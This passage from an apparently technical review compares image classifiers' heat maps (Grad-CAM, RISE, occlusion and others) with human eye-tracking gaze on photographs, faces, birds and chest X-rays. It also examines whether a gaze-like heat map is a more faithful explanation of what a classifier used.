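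The model's search maps correlated at 0.73 with the gaze of people searching, but at only 0.15 with the gaze of people viewing freely. Its free-viewing maps correlated at 0.48 with free-viewing gaze and 0.35 with search gaze. The same pattern appeared in scenes without the object, though the correlation between search maps and search gaze fell to 0.45.

These maps come from a model's answers to instructions, not from Grad-CAM or RISE, but they show that changing only the human task can move a correlation from 0.15 to 0.73. A classifier's heat map for "stop sign" also concerns one class, so it should resemble the gaze of someone looking for a stop sign more than that of someone memorising the street. If so, free-viewing data, such as the MIT1003 recordings used as the standard for RISE and Grad-CAM on a vision transformer, would understate how well heat maps match gaze.

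### Why one central object makes maps agree

When a picture has one main object, both the viewer and the classifier have few other places to find evidence. Müller and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how much this alone contributes. During spontaneous viewing, the 25 people together looked at 11 per cent of the average object picture, 18.5 per cent of an indoor scene and 22.6 per cent of a landscape. Suppose Grad-CAM's brightest 5 per cent always fell somewhere within that area, but at random. The expected Dice overlap would be

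$$\frac{5}{11}\approx0.45,\qquad \frac{5}{18.5}\approx0.27,\qquad \frac{5}{22.6}\approx0.22$$

The measured scores were 0.40, 0.20 and 0.13. Grad-CAM could reach 0.40 just by finding the lighthouse, so that score is no evidence that the network and the viewers relied on the same part of it, and often they did not. According to the estimate, much of the decline from objects to landscapes would occur even if Grad-CAM were equally good at finding the area people look at. The measured scores fall more steeply than the estimates, so Grad-CAM probably highlighted places outside that area more often in landscapes.

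If the object is also in the middle, where photographers tend to put it, a map can find it without any information about the picture. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) suggests that this habit may be the main reason for centre bias. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) scored how well boxes derived from different maps matched the true positions of objects in ImageNet photographs. A map that always marks the centre scored 48.9, and a baseline trained on the objects' positions scored 65.6. On the same measure, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives 62.4 for CAM, which is almost identical to Grad-CAM on a ResNet50. The centre map, which is the same for every photograph, therefore gets more than three quarters of CAM's score.

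Gaze data show a similar effect. In Sirotkina's analysis of MIT1003, 67 per cent of gaze fell within a central circle covering about a fifth of the frame. A centre patch had an AUC of 0.828, compared with 0.640 for RISE with a vision transformer on the same collection in another study. The two studies may have computed AUC slightly differently, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of almost 0.2.

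A soft heat map that is brightest in the middle of an object may also match gaze within the object partly because of the map's shape. *Reconciling saliency and object center-bias hypotheses in explaining free-viewing fixations* (2015) describes a bias in fixations towards the centre of objects. In a model of visual conspicuousness, scores also fell from an object's centre towards its edge.

One way to reduce these effects is to leave out pictures whose human maps favour the centre. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016), in which people unblurred pictures with a mouse, found that a plain centre map had a rank correlation of 0.458 with the human maps, compared with 0.623 between different people's maps. The researchers then removed every human map that correlated positively with the centre map. On the remaining pictures, networks built to answer questions matched people better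 than did a general gaze model, whose earlier score had depended heavily on the centre.

### A glance of 150 milliseconds

Van Dyck and colleagues tried to give people and networks comparable conditions. The convolutional networks they tested process a picture in a single pass from the first layer to the last. The brain's first pass takes about 150 milliseconds, after which later stages begin to send signals back to earlier ones. The researchers therefore analysed the first 150 milliseconds of gaze within the picture separately from later gaze. In some trials, people saw a picture for 150 milliseconds and named it. In an equal number, they saw a picture for three seconds and rated how arousing and pleasant it was. People could not tell in advance which kind of trial it was, so they had no reason to start looking at the picture differently in one kind than in the other.

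The researchers gave people and networks the same twelve categories, such as dog, train and bed. They also trained two networks, a ResNet18 and vNet, which has progressively larger filter areas, on the same set of roughly 15,000 pictures. A third network, another ResNet18, had already been trained on the much larger ImageNet collection.

| | Correct answers | Same block as early gaze | Mean absolute error, later gaze |
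|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.0% | – | – |
| vNet | 76.4% | 17.1% | 0.22 |
| ResNet18 | 70.5% | 11.7% | 0.29 |
| ResNet18 with ImageNet training | 95.5% | lowest of the three | 0.32 |

The most accurate network was thus the least similar to people. Van Dyck and colleagues conclude that vNet's filter sizes make it more human-like. Its agreement of 17.1 per cent is well above the 6.25 per cent expected by chance with 16 blocks.

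But that standard is too easy. Almost all the average fixations lay in the four central blocks, so picking one of those four at random for every picture would match gaze about 25 per cent of the time, more often than vNet did. The peaks of vNet's maps were mostly in the central blocks, while the two ResNets' peaks were more often near the margin. vNet's advantage may therefore reflect only where its peaks tend to fall, whatever the picture shows.

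The heat maps agreed more closely with gaze for pictures of people and animals than for pictures of lifeless objects, and for pictures that viewers rated as more arousing or more pleasant. The researchers suspect that faces explain the difference between living things and objects, since people detect faces very efficiently. General image statistics such as texture had no clear effect, and neither did difficulty. The heat maps were about as close to gaze on 60 pictures that people recognised but both newly trained networks got wrong as on 145 that people and both networks got right. A good match with gaze therefore did not indicate that the network had recognised the object.

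Agreement on blocks also varied with the layer used to make the Grad-CAM maps. It was highest for early layers, dropped for middle ones and rose again for late ones. Early layers respond to edges and colours that many classes share, so their higher agreement is another reason to doubt that block agreement measures shared evidence for the category.

### Obstacles on the pavement

In a smaller study, *Visual Perception of Obstacles*, Kyriakides, Thoma and colleagues (2024) had 35 students search 20 street photographs for obstacles such as holes, traffic cones and parked vehicles. They compared the students' gaze with Grad-CAM maps from seven networks. Maps from the vision transformer ViT-B/16 matched gaze most closely on average, and those from Swin-B, another transformer, matched it least closely.

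This is weak evidence about the networks. There were only two photographs per type of obstacle, and Kyriakides and colleagues call their results preliminary. Their measure sums brightness differences over 196 blocks, so, like mean absolute error, it gives better scores to mostly dark heat maps. They report no result for a black map or a centre patch. On MIT1003, where the measures did not depend on overall brightness, Grad-CAM maps from a ViT-B/16 matched gaze poorly.

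### What remains unknown about RISE

All the classifier heat maps in these three experiments came from Grad-CAM. The effects of picture type may not carry over to RISE, because they can reverse even between two gradient-based methods. In a follow-up, *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2023), people classified pictures from only the parts that a heat map marked as most important. With Grad-CAM, this was easy for indoor scenes and landscapes but hard for objects. With XRAI, a gradient-based method that scores whole regions, the pattern was reversed. The experiment measured how useful the marked parts were to people, not how well they matched gaze.

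RISE might do particularly badly on landscapes. If a classifier can recognise a desert from any large patch of sand, hiding half the picture hardly changes the probability of "desert". All pixels then get similar scores, and sampling noise may determine which 5 per cent of the map is brightest. Grad-CAM doesn't have this problem, since it needs no random masks. But RISE would avoid the coarse grid of peaks that limited van Dyck and colleagues' comparison. They recommend adding occlusion, a simpler perturbation-based method, to obtain a resolution closer to that of gaze.

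The direct comparisons of Grad-CAM and RISE on convolutional networks did not vary the kind of picture, so they cannot show how much it affects the match. Running RISE on Müller and colleagues' 60 pictures would be a simple next step, since they have published the pictures, gaze data and code.

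## How well do heat maps match gaze on birds, faces and medical images?

Stefani and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's heat maps correlated with human gaze at 0.74 on photographs of birds, 0.68 on faces and only 0.15 on chest X-rays. Results on everyday photographs suggested such a drop, since the two kinds of map agreed best when a picture had one main object. But the viewer's task also differs with an X-ray, because a radiologist has to check the whole chest for anything abnormal, while a heat map shows only what raised the score of one diagnosis.

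### Three collections of gaze data

Rong, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected the bird data for *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification*. They used 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 25 participants with no special knowledge of birds, five of whom viewed each photograph. Participants first compared examples of two similar species, such as the barn swallow and the tree swallow, for as long as they liked. They then saw a photograph of one of the two for three seconds and had to say which species it was. This task draws the eyes to whatever distinguishes that pair, whereas the classifier has to tell all 200 species apart.

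For faces, Ruiu, Fadda and colleagues (2024), in *Uniss-FGD*, recorded the gaze of 20 students and university staff as they looked at pictures of 40 people, each with a happy, a sad and a neutral expression. The viewers looked at each picture for three seconds without any task, while the classifiers had to label it with one of seven emotions.

The X-ray data come from *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking*, in which Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues (2021) tracked a single radiologist's gaze while he dictated reports on 1,083 chest X-rays. A third of the patients had pneumonia, a third had congestive heart failure (in which fluid can build up in the lungs), and a third had a normal chest. The tracker's average error was about 1 per cent of the screen's width and 5 per cent of its height, which is less than one cell of the Grad-CAM maps in this study.

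The radiologist and the classifier had different tasks here too. The classifier chose between the three groups, and its labels came from patients' diagnoses on leaving the emergency department, which doctors base partly on laboratory tests and physical examinations. The radiologist had only the picture, and he seldom named pneumonia or heart failure. He mostly described what he could see, such as a cloudy area in a lung.

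### Three network designs

Stefani and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a vision transformer and a Vision Mamba on each kind of picture, without using the gaze data. A Vision Mamba processes the patches of a picture in sequence, in both directions, and updates a running summary with each patch. Its heat maps came from MambaLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between the heat maps and gaze on the test pictures.

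| Network | Heat-map method | Birds | Faces | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| ResNet50 | Ablation-CAM | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| ResNet50 | Score-CAM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Vision transformer | attention-based | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Vision Mamba | MambaLRP | 0.13 | −0.11 | −0.01 |

Accuracy doesn't explain which networks' maps matched gaze best. The transformer was the most accurate network on all three kinds of image, at 87.6 per cent on birds, 97.9 on faces and 81.3 on X-rays, yet ResNet50's maps matched gaze better on birds and faces. On birds, Vision Mamba and ResNet50 were almost equally accurate (84.3 and 84.5 per cent), but their maps' correlations with gaze were 0.13 and 0.74.

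The heat-map methods may account for much of this. ResNet50's soft maps start from a 14 by 14 grid and suit a blurred gaze map better than the other two networks' maps do. The transformer's maps start from a finer 28 by 28 grid, and MambaLRP marks scattered points. RISE works the same way on all three networks, so it could help to show whether Vision Mamba really identifies birds from places where people don't look.

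The networks' heat maps also differ from one another. The correlation between ResNet50's Grad-CAM maps and the transformer's maps was 0.74 on birds, 0.70 on faces and 0.22 on X-rays. So poor agreement on X-rays also occurs between two fairly accurate classifiers, not only between a classifier and a person.

Stefani and colleagues added up the class probabilities of two networks to test whether networks with unrelated heat maps do better together, since they might make different mistakes. The maps of ResNet50 and Vision Mamba were nearly unrelated on both emotions and birds. Together the two networks reached 99.3 per cent on emotions, better than either alone, but only 82.2 per cent on birds, worse than either alone.

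### Matching the bird but not the wing

The correlation of 0.74 on birds is higher than the results on everyday photographs, but it is hard to interpret because Stefani and colleagues give no comparison scores for a centre patch, an outline of the bird or another group of viewers. Most of the correlation could come from the heat map and the gaze map both highlighting the bird.

Rong and colleagues found evidence that people and a ResNet50 concentrated on different parts of photographs. They blanked out all but the highest-ranked pixels in a gaze map or heat map, trained a new network on the masked photographs, and measured its accuracy on test photographs masked the same way. With 5 per cent of the pixels visible, accuracy was 81 per cent for gaze maps and around 70 per cent for heat maps. In one photograph, people looked mostly at the white feathers on a bird's black wing, while the heat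 maps highlighted its yellow head.

Gaze's advantage over Grad-CAM shrank as more pixels became visible. Averaged over all proportions of visible pixels, gaze scored 0.716 and Grad-CAM 0.706. The test measures how much a new network can learn from the visible pixels, not whether Grad-CAM correctly showed what the old network used. For example, a network may well rely on a bird's head even when the wing would be more useful for classification.

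On faces, people looked mostly at the nose and around the eyes, while ResNet50's maps were brightest around the mouth and cheeks. The correlation still reached 0.68, but a broad patch on the nose and another on the mouth would be enough to produce that value. Two round patches of equal width correlate at 0.68 when their centres are 1.24 widths apart, where the width is the standard deviation of the blur.

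People and networks can also be similarly accurate while their maps differ. An, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Simulating Human Psychophysical Testing*, tested both on faces made of coarse dots, which imitate what a visual implant might provide. For one kind of dot, the best network's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's at eight of nine levels of picture quality. Its Grad-CAM maps still marked different regions from the eye-tracking maps.

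### Vision Mamba on X-rays

In Stefani and colleagues' study, Vision Mamba's heat maps for X-rays had the highest Jensen-Shannon similarity (0.82) and chi-square similarity (0.87) to gaze of any maps tested, yet almost no correlation with it (−0.01). The researchers conclude that the maps marked the right region with the wrong intensities.

This reading is hard to maintain, because two maps that share a region are both bright inside it and dark outside it, which alone makes them correlate. For example, if both maps are zero outside the same half of the picture, and their values inside it are unrelated and have a standard deviation of half their average, the maps still correlate at 0.67. A correlation near zero suggests that the shared region is practically the whole picture. On the 976 training X-rays the correlation was −0.14, so the maps were, if anything, brighter where the radiologist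 looked less.

Nearly even maps can reach such scores even when they are unrelated. Their chi-square similarity is then roughly

$$1-\frac{v_H^2+v_G^2}{2}$$

where $v_H$ and $v_G$ are again the standard deviations of the heat map and the gaze map, each divided by the map's average. If both are 0.35, the similarity is 0.88 and the correlation is 0, very close to what Vision Mamba got. A completely uniform heat map has $v_H=0$ and would score 0.94. Vision Mamba's high scores are therefore no evidence that its maps contained any information about the radiologist's gaze. It was also the least accurate network on X-rays, at 63.6 per cent.

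Another problem with the Jensen-Shannon figures is that most are lower than Stefani and colleagues' formula allows. By that formula, the similarity can't be lower than the average of 1 and the chi-square similarity. For Vision Mamba that minimum is 0.94, but the reported figure is 0.82. The numbers would fit if the software had returned the square root of the divergence, computed with natural logarithms, which is the default in a widely used Python library. Vision Mamba's similarity by the stated formula would then be about 0.95. The discrepancy hardly affects the ranking of the methods, but the figures aren't comparable with Jensen-Shannon scores from other studies.

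Vision Mamba's Jensen-Shannon score on the training X-rays was 0.74. The gap to 0.82 is much larger than the usual variation between pictures. Stefani and colleagues suspect a numerical weakness in MambaLRP, but they used the same network and method on both sets, so a difference in how they prepared the pictures or maps seems at least as likely. For the other networks, training and test scores were close, which shows that the match with gaze doesn't depend on the network having seen the picture in training.

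#### Freezing the transformer

Stefani and colleagues also took a second transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its final layer and the extra token from which it computes the class score.

| Transformer, test X-rays | Jensen-Shannon similarity | Chi-square similarity | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 81.3% |
| Mostly frozen | 0.65 | 0.56 | −0.04 | 73.8% |

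They take the rise in Jensen-Shannon similarity to suggest that freezing can make explanations of medical images more stable and meaningful. But the correlation fell from a weak match to none. As with Vision Mamba, a more evenly spread heat map would raise the other two similarity scores without marking the right places. On birds and faces, where the gaze maps are more concentrated, freezing lowered all three scores. The effect was worst on faces, where the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.28 and accuracy from 97.9 to 70.2 per cent.

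### Radiologists look for everything

In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) had already compared Grad-CAM with radiologists' gaze, using better reference points. They used 91 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each read while dictating a report. They scored each heat map against the average gaze of four radiologists at a time, and scored the fifth radiologist's gaze against the same average.

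Their classifier scored 14 labels separately, mostly abnormalities, so each X-ray had 14 Grad-CAM maps. Averaging only the maps for labels the network considered present gave a correlation with gaze of 0.25, while averaging all 14 gave 0.44. The researchers attribute the difference to radiologists having to look for every abnormality, including those the patient doesn't have.

The same explanation may apply to Score-CAM's lead on X-rays in the newer study. In the version that Stefani and colleagues describe, a feature map's weight is proportional to $e^p$, where $p$ is the class probability when the picture is masked with that feature map. Since $p$ lies between 0 and 1, no feature map can get more than $e\approx2.7$ times the weight of another, and none gets a negative weight. The result is close to a plain average of all the feature maps, which shows where the network detected anything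 at all. Such a map would match a radiologist's gaze better than a map of the evidence for one diagnosis, and it would vary less from picture to picture, as Score-CAM's scores did. It would also explain the diagnosis less specifically.

A filled outline of the lungs and the area between them did better than any of the heat maps on the ordinary measures:

| Map compared with radiologists' gaze | Correlation | AUC | Corrected correlation | Shuffled AUC |
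|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Filled lung outline | 0.64 | 0.74 | −0.19 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM, all labels | 0.44 | 0.70 | −0.07 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM, all labels, network with attention gates | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.53 |

The outline's correlation with radiologists' gaze is 0.64, as high as another radiologist's. Chests look much alike on X-rays, so most of the similarity in radiologists' gaze comes from their all looking at the chest. To correct for this, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues aligned the lungs in all the X-rays and computed the average gaze pattern. They then subtracted each map's correlation with that average from its correlation with the actual gaze.

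After the correction, one version of Grad-CAM scored the same as another radiologist's gaze. This version used a network with attention gates, which are learned masks that multiply the feature maps. The researchers conclude that, after controlling for the common pattern, heat maps can match a radiologist's gaze as closely as another radiologist's gaze does.

Grad-CAM and another radiologist scored equally on the corrected correlation, which is the correlation with the actual gaze minus the correlation with the average pattern. This is weak evidence that they match gaze equally well, because a random map would score 0, only 0.03 lower. The other radiologist's gaze correlated at 0.63 with the actual gaze and therefore at about 0.60 with the average pattern, while Grad-CAM's figures were 0.34 and 0.31. Grad-CAM therefore missed most of what the radiologists shared. On shuffled AUC, where chance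 is 0.50, it got about half as far above chance as another radiologist did.

Grad-CAM matched radiologists' gaze better on abnormal X-rays than on normal ones. Its corrected correlation was 0.045 on the 74 X-rays that most of the radiologists considered abnormal and −0.047 on the 17 normal ones. The radiologists also agreed with one another more on the abnormal X-rays, with a score of 0.048 compared with −0.056 on the normal ones. An abnormality gives both the network and the radiologists something specific to focus on, but 17 normal X-rays are too few for a precise comparison.

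Later research has mostly used gaze to train networks instead of to test heat maps. *When Eye-Tracking Meets Machine Learning*, a 2024 review, lists such work in pathology, mammography, ultrasound, PET scanning and chest X-rays. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) trained a model partly on radiologists' gaze, and the gaze it predicted for other X-rays agreed with the radiologists'. The paper also shows Grad-CAM maps for patients with a collapsed lung that mark the edges and tops of the lungs, where a doctor would look. But the researchers judged these maps by eye, and results from a model trained to imitate gaze can't show how well an ordinary classifier's heat maps match gaze.

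### What expertise changes

Novices in the bird experiment looked for a difference they had just learned, whereas radiologists follow routines. In *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), five radiologists read the same 41 X-rays, and their gaze positions over time correlated at 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically, which the researchers attribute to clinical training. Radiologists following a routine also look at areas that turn out to be healthy. These areas become bright in the gaze map even though they contributed to the diagnosis only by ruling other things out.

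*Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (2025) models radiologists' reading styles, which range from systematic scanning to reacting to whatever stands out. It cautions that some fixations, especially early ones, may have no specific diagnostic aim, but a gaze map adds all fixations together. It would probably be fairer to compare the heat map for "pneumonia" with only the fixations the radiologist made while describing the cloudy area. Karargyris and colleagues recorded the time of every dictated word, so their data would allow this.

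In *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions*, Duong, Johny and colleagues (2024) raise the possibility that an expert may notice the main clue at once and then spend longer on less obvious features. The gaze map would then be rather dark at the most important place in the picture.

### Geneticists and faces

Duong and colleagues tested this kind of expertise directly. Clinical geneticists learn to recognise the facial features that some genetic conditions cause. The researchers showed 22 clinicians and 22 non-clinicians 16 photographs for seven seconds each. Ten were of children or teenagers with a genetic condition, such as Down syndrome or Noonan syndrome, and six were of unaffected people. The viewers had to say whether the person had a condition and, if so, which one.

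Clinicians correctly told affected from unaffected people 85.6 per cent of the time, and non-clinicians 76.9 per cent. The classifier, an average of five networks, made no mistakes on that question and gave the exact label for 13 of the 16 photographs.

The heat maps show the evidence for the correct condition. The researchers made them with occlusion, a perturbation-based method like RISE, by sliding a black square of 20 by 20 pixels across pictures 448 pixels wide. They then kept only the brightest 7 per cent of the face in each heat map, to match the area left in the gaze maps of the clinicians who had answered correctly. They measured the overlap as intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

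The overlap between heat maps and clinicians' gaze averaged 0.15 over nine photographs, compared with 0.47 between clinicians' and non-clinicians' gaze. Duong and colleagues conclude that people and the classifier process faces very differently.

The overlap of 0.15 is low, but higher than the score of about 0.04 expected for two randomly placed regions that each cover 7 per cent of the face. It is equivalent to a Dice overlap of 0.26, which falls between the scores that Müller and colleagues found for Grad-CAM on indoor scenes (0.20) and on single objects (0.40) when people looked spontaneously.

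The way the researchers prepared the gaze maps probably also lowered the score. Everyone looks at the eyes, nose and mouth, so they subtracted each group's average gaze pattern to bring out what was specific to a photograph, but they subtracted nothing comparable from the heat maps. If the classifier relied on the eyes in every photograph, its heat maps still highlighted them, although the subtraction had removed much of the eye region from the gaze maps. The study also reports a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 11.15, but that number mostly reflects how the researchers handled zeros, because more than 90 per cent of the face was set to zero in both maps.

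Clinicians and non-clinicians differed more clearly in the places they looked at most. When the researchers kept only the most-viewed 3 to 4 per cent of the face, the overlap between the two groups fell from 0.47 to 0.34. On the photograph of a child with Down syndrome, clinicians looked at a wide area around the eyes and at the ears, which can be distinctive in that condition. But when the researchers outlined the known signs of each condition and measured how soon and how long people looked at them, they found no pattern that separated the groups.

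### Diffuse disease

Pneumonia is often confined to one area, and the radiologist's gaze settled there. In heart failure, his gaze fell on the enlarged heart, the roots of the lungs and generally across both lungs. Karargyris and colleagues describe his gaze on normal X-rays as skipping around without focus. He also made significantly fewer fixations on normal X-rays than on diseased ones, so the gaze maps for normal X-rays are based on less data.

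Heart failure is difficult for a heat map because the evidence is a change in texture over a large area, and a classifier may need only part of that area. The heat map can then correctly mark one small part while the radiologist, who has to describe how far the disease extends, looks at all of it. In an example from Stefani and colleagues, ResNet50's maps covered the whole area of the heart and lungs, while the other two networks' maps marked small spots. The researchers think the broad maps would seem more natural to a radiologist, which concerns plausibility. A normal X-ray is even harder because the evidence is the absence of any abnormality across the whole image.

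### Where RISE comes in

None of these comparisons on birds, faces and X-rays included RISE. Its direct comparisons with gaze used everyday photographs, a few of which showed birds, such as Muddamsetty and colleagues' flamingo. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues mention two other comparisons of heat maps with gaze, one by Muddamsetty and colleagues on pictures of the retina and one by others on iris recognition with Grad-CAM, but criticise both for lacking a strong baseline for the biases in gaze. The occlusion maps of faces are the closest substitute, but we can infer little about RISE from them because RISE hides far more of the picture at once.

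RISE would probably have the same trouble with diffuse disease as with deserts. Suppose that heart failure shows in six zones of the lungs, and that the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9 if at least one zone is visible and 0.1 if all six are hidden. Each mask hides each zone with a probability of one half, so all six disappear in only one mask out of 64. The RISE score is 0.9 for the lungs and

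$$0.9-\frac{0.8}{64}\approx0.888$$

for the rest of the picture, a gap of about 0.012. If the disease were in a single zone, the scores would be 0.9 and 0.5, and the gap would be 0.4.

With 8,000 masks, uneven coverage alone causes errors of about 0.01 in these scores. This noise would nearly hide the lungs in the map for heart failure but would hardly affect the map for a single patch of pneumonia. Dividing by the actual coverage, as PCB-RISE does, would reduce the error to about 0.002. This correction could therefore determine whether a RISE map of heart failure is readable, although it should change little on a photograph of a lion.

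## Is a heat map that resembles human gaze a better explanation?

Resembling human gaze doesn't make a heat map a more accurate account of the classifier, though it may make the map easier to accept. When researchers adjusted heat maps to look more like gaze maps, the heat maps became slightly less faithful to the classifier in most tests. Whether gaze-like maps help people understand a classifier is less clear, because the experiments with users compared heat-map methods that differ in many ways besides their match with gaze.

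### What the case for gaze assumes

People trying to recognise something tend to look at the features that distinguish it from similar things. Liu and colleagues therefore expect gaze to indicate features that are useful for the task and make sense to a reader. If only a few parts of a picture are informative, an accurate classifier has to use them too. A heat map that is bright elsewhere then suggests a fault in the classifier or in the map.

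This argument assumes that people look at the informative parts of a picture and that the other parts contain no good evidence. Rong and colleagues' bird experiment supports the first assumption, since a network learned more from the pixels people had looked at most than from those the heat maps ranked highest. But if the heat maps correctly showed what the original classifier used, it found good evidence in other parts of the birds, contrary to the second assumption.

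People can also misjudge what is informative. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, a follow-up by Müller and colleagues, describes a 2019 experiment in which people ranked 50 segments of a scene by how relevant they were to its category. They ranked the main object first and neglected its surroundings, which a network's heat maps ranked higher. When other people saw the segments one by one, they needed fewer of the network's segments than of the human ones to recognise the scene. Deliberate ranking differs from gaze, so this is only indirect evidence about eye movements, but it suggests that people's misjudgements can cause a poor match.

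Another argument for heat maps that resemble human gaze is that they mark familiar features, so readers can make sense of them. A reader who can't make sense of a heat map may distrust a good classifier. But the extra trust is a benefit only if the classifier deserves it. If gaze-like maps raise trust in good and bad classifiers alike, they don't help the reader tell the two apart.

### What the case against gaze assumes

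If a classifier recognises horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the image, an accurate heat map will highlight that corner and match human gaze poorly. The same can happen when a classifier uses the texture of a horse's coat or the fence behind it, which may be good evidence even if nobody looks there. This objection to judging heat maps by their resemblance to gaze requires only that classifiers sometimes rely on things people ignore and that users can't tell in advance when this happens, both of which were true of the copyright tag.

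The problem can be stated more exactly. Suppose we knew how much the classifier's output really depended on each part of a picture, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between this true map and the gaze map. If a heat map correlates with gaze at $r$, its correlation $t$ with the true map must lie in the range

$$r\rho-\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-\rho^2)}\;\le\;t\;\le\;r\rho+\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-\rho^2)}$$

If $r$ and $\rho$ are both 0.9, $t$ is at least 0.62, so a heat map that closely matches gaze must be fairly faithful. If $\rho$ is only 0.3, a heat map that has a correlation of 0.9 with gaze has a correlation of at most 0.69 with the true map, and that correlation may be slightly negative. A perfect heat map of that classifier would have a correlation of only 0.3 with gaze.

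A close match between a heat map and human gaze is evidence that the heat map is faithful to the classifier only if we already know that the classifier uses the parts of the image that people look at. We usually make the heat map to find that out.

Gaze data still has some uses. Researchers can sometimes show that a classifier depends on the parts of a picture people look at by altering the picture, as when they cut out the copyright tag and the neural network's output hardly changed. A heat-map method whose maps miss those parts is then probably wrong. A mismatch with gaze can also be a warning, as with the bright corner in the horse picture. But choosing a method by how closely its maps match gaze would favour one that left out the tag.

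### Heat maps fitted to gaze

Liu and colleagues tested how faithful gaze is as an explanation. They used 144 ImageNet photographs from 18 classes, with gaze recorded during Qi and colleagues' classification and explanation tasks. The classifiers were two convolutional networks, ResNet50, which got 91.0 per cent of the photographs right, and Xception, which got 88.9 per cent.

Liu and colleagues treated the gaze maps as heat maps and ran insertion and deletion tests on them, adding or removing 1 per cent of the picture at a time. The gaze maps from both tasks were less faithful than the Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps. The researchers conclude that people and these classifiers rely on different features.

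They then built a method that learns from gaze how to combine a network's activations and gradients. It is called HAG-XAI, for human attention-guided explainable AI. For an image classifier, its map is

$$S=K_2 * \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m \big(K_1 * \varphi(g^m)\big)\odot\psi(A^m)\Big)$$

where $A^m$ is a feature map and $g^m$ holds the derivatives of the class score with respect to its cells. The functions $\varphi$ and $\psi$ multiply positive values by one learned number and negative values by another. $K_1$ and $K_2$ are Gaussian blurs with learned widths and strengths, $*$ means applying the blur, and $\odot$ means multiplying cell by cell. The method has only eight learned numbers in all, and they are the same for every picture, so it can't memorise where people looked. Liu and colleagues chose them to make the maps as similar as possible to gaze, and tested them on photographs held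 back from the fitting.

The correlation with gaze rose for both networks and both tasks, and exceeded 0.7 for gaze recorded during explanation. Faithfulness fell slightly, except on the insertion score for Xception, which was better than that of the other methods. The journal version by Liu and colleagues reports that user trust also rose for image classifiers, although faithfulness fell. For object detectors, which also have to locate each object, gaze maps were mostly more faithful than the existing heat maps, and fitting to gaze improved plausibility, faithfulness and trust.

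The learned numbers may explain why the maps of image classifiers became more like gaze but less faithful. Negative gradients helped the maps match gaze. At the last layer of these networks, a negative gradient belongs to a pattern that lowers the class score. If the method counts such patterns as positive, the map shows where the network detected evidence for or against the class. People may well look at all these places, but the map no longer shows what raised the score.

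The fitting also favoured a wide blur of the gradients, which is odd because both networks end in global average pooling. This makes the gradients the same in every cell of a feature map, so blurring can change them only near the edges. If the software treats everything beyond the edge as zero, a common default, the blur lowers the weight of the outer cells. With the 9 by 9 cell blur used for classifiers, a corner cell would keep about 31 per cent of its weight and a cell in the middle of an edge about 56 per cent. Part of the better match with gaze may therefore be a centre bias unrelated to what the classifier used.

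### Training the network instead of the map

Another approach keeps the same heat-map method but trains the network so that its maps look more human. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* describes such training for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, using 10,000 photographs and their mouse-based human maps from SALICON. The SALICON participants did not have to classify anything.

The network's own map came from attention rollout. This method averages the attention weights in each layer and multiplies these averages across layers to estimate how much each patch contributed to the extra token that the network uses to compute its class scores. Rollout doesn't use the class scores, so it gives the same map for every class.

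The training gave equal weight to bringing the rollout map closer to the human map and keeping the extra token in the last layer close to its value in the original network. Only the attention weights, about a third of the network, could change. A control network received the same training, but each photograph came with the human map of a different photograph.

On 5,000 other photographs, the trained network matched the human maps better than the original and the control did on all five similarity measures, including correlation, NSS and AUC. The gain was largest on photographs where people disagreed most about where to look. The study also measured three tendencies of human attention. The first two rows of the table give the difference in average attention per pixel, on the study's own scale. Entropy measures how widely a map spreads over the picture.

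| | People | Original network | Control | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and animals minus other objects | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Small objects minus large ones | 0.030 | −0.007 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| Entropy, in bits | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

Every value moved towards the human one, but most of the gap remained. The gap in preference for people and animals narrowed by about a seventh, and by about half as much in the control, which had no correct maps. The gap in entropy narrowed by about a tenth. The original network's entropy was equal to that of an even map covering 87 per cent of the picture, compared with 85 per cent for the trained network and 65 per cent for people. The preference for object size changed the most, from slightly favouring large objects in the original network to slightly favouring small ones in the trained network.

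Accuracy stayed the same. On ImageNet photographs, the results were 222 times more probable if the training had no effect on accuracy than if it had one. The ratio was 243 for photographs distorted by effects such as fog or compression, and 89 for ObjectNet, a collection that shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds. This is strong evidence that the training did not reduce accuracy, whereas freezing most of a transformer's layers for medical images did.

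But the stable accuracy makes the new maps harder to interpret. The training rewarded the network for keeping its final token unchanged and froze the layer that turns this token into class scores. The rollout maps may therefore have changed while the evidence behind the answers stayed much the same. Insertion and deletion tests before and after training would help check this, but the study compared only similarity, human-like tendencies and accuracy.

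Contrary to the study's argument, the network could have acquired its reversed preference for small objects merely by learning to imitate where people look. The human maps contain that preference, so a network that learned to reproduce them would acquire it too. The control shows that the correct pairing of maps and photographs matters, but it can't distinguish imitation from a change in how the network recognises objects.

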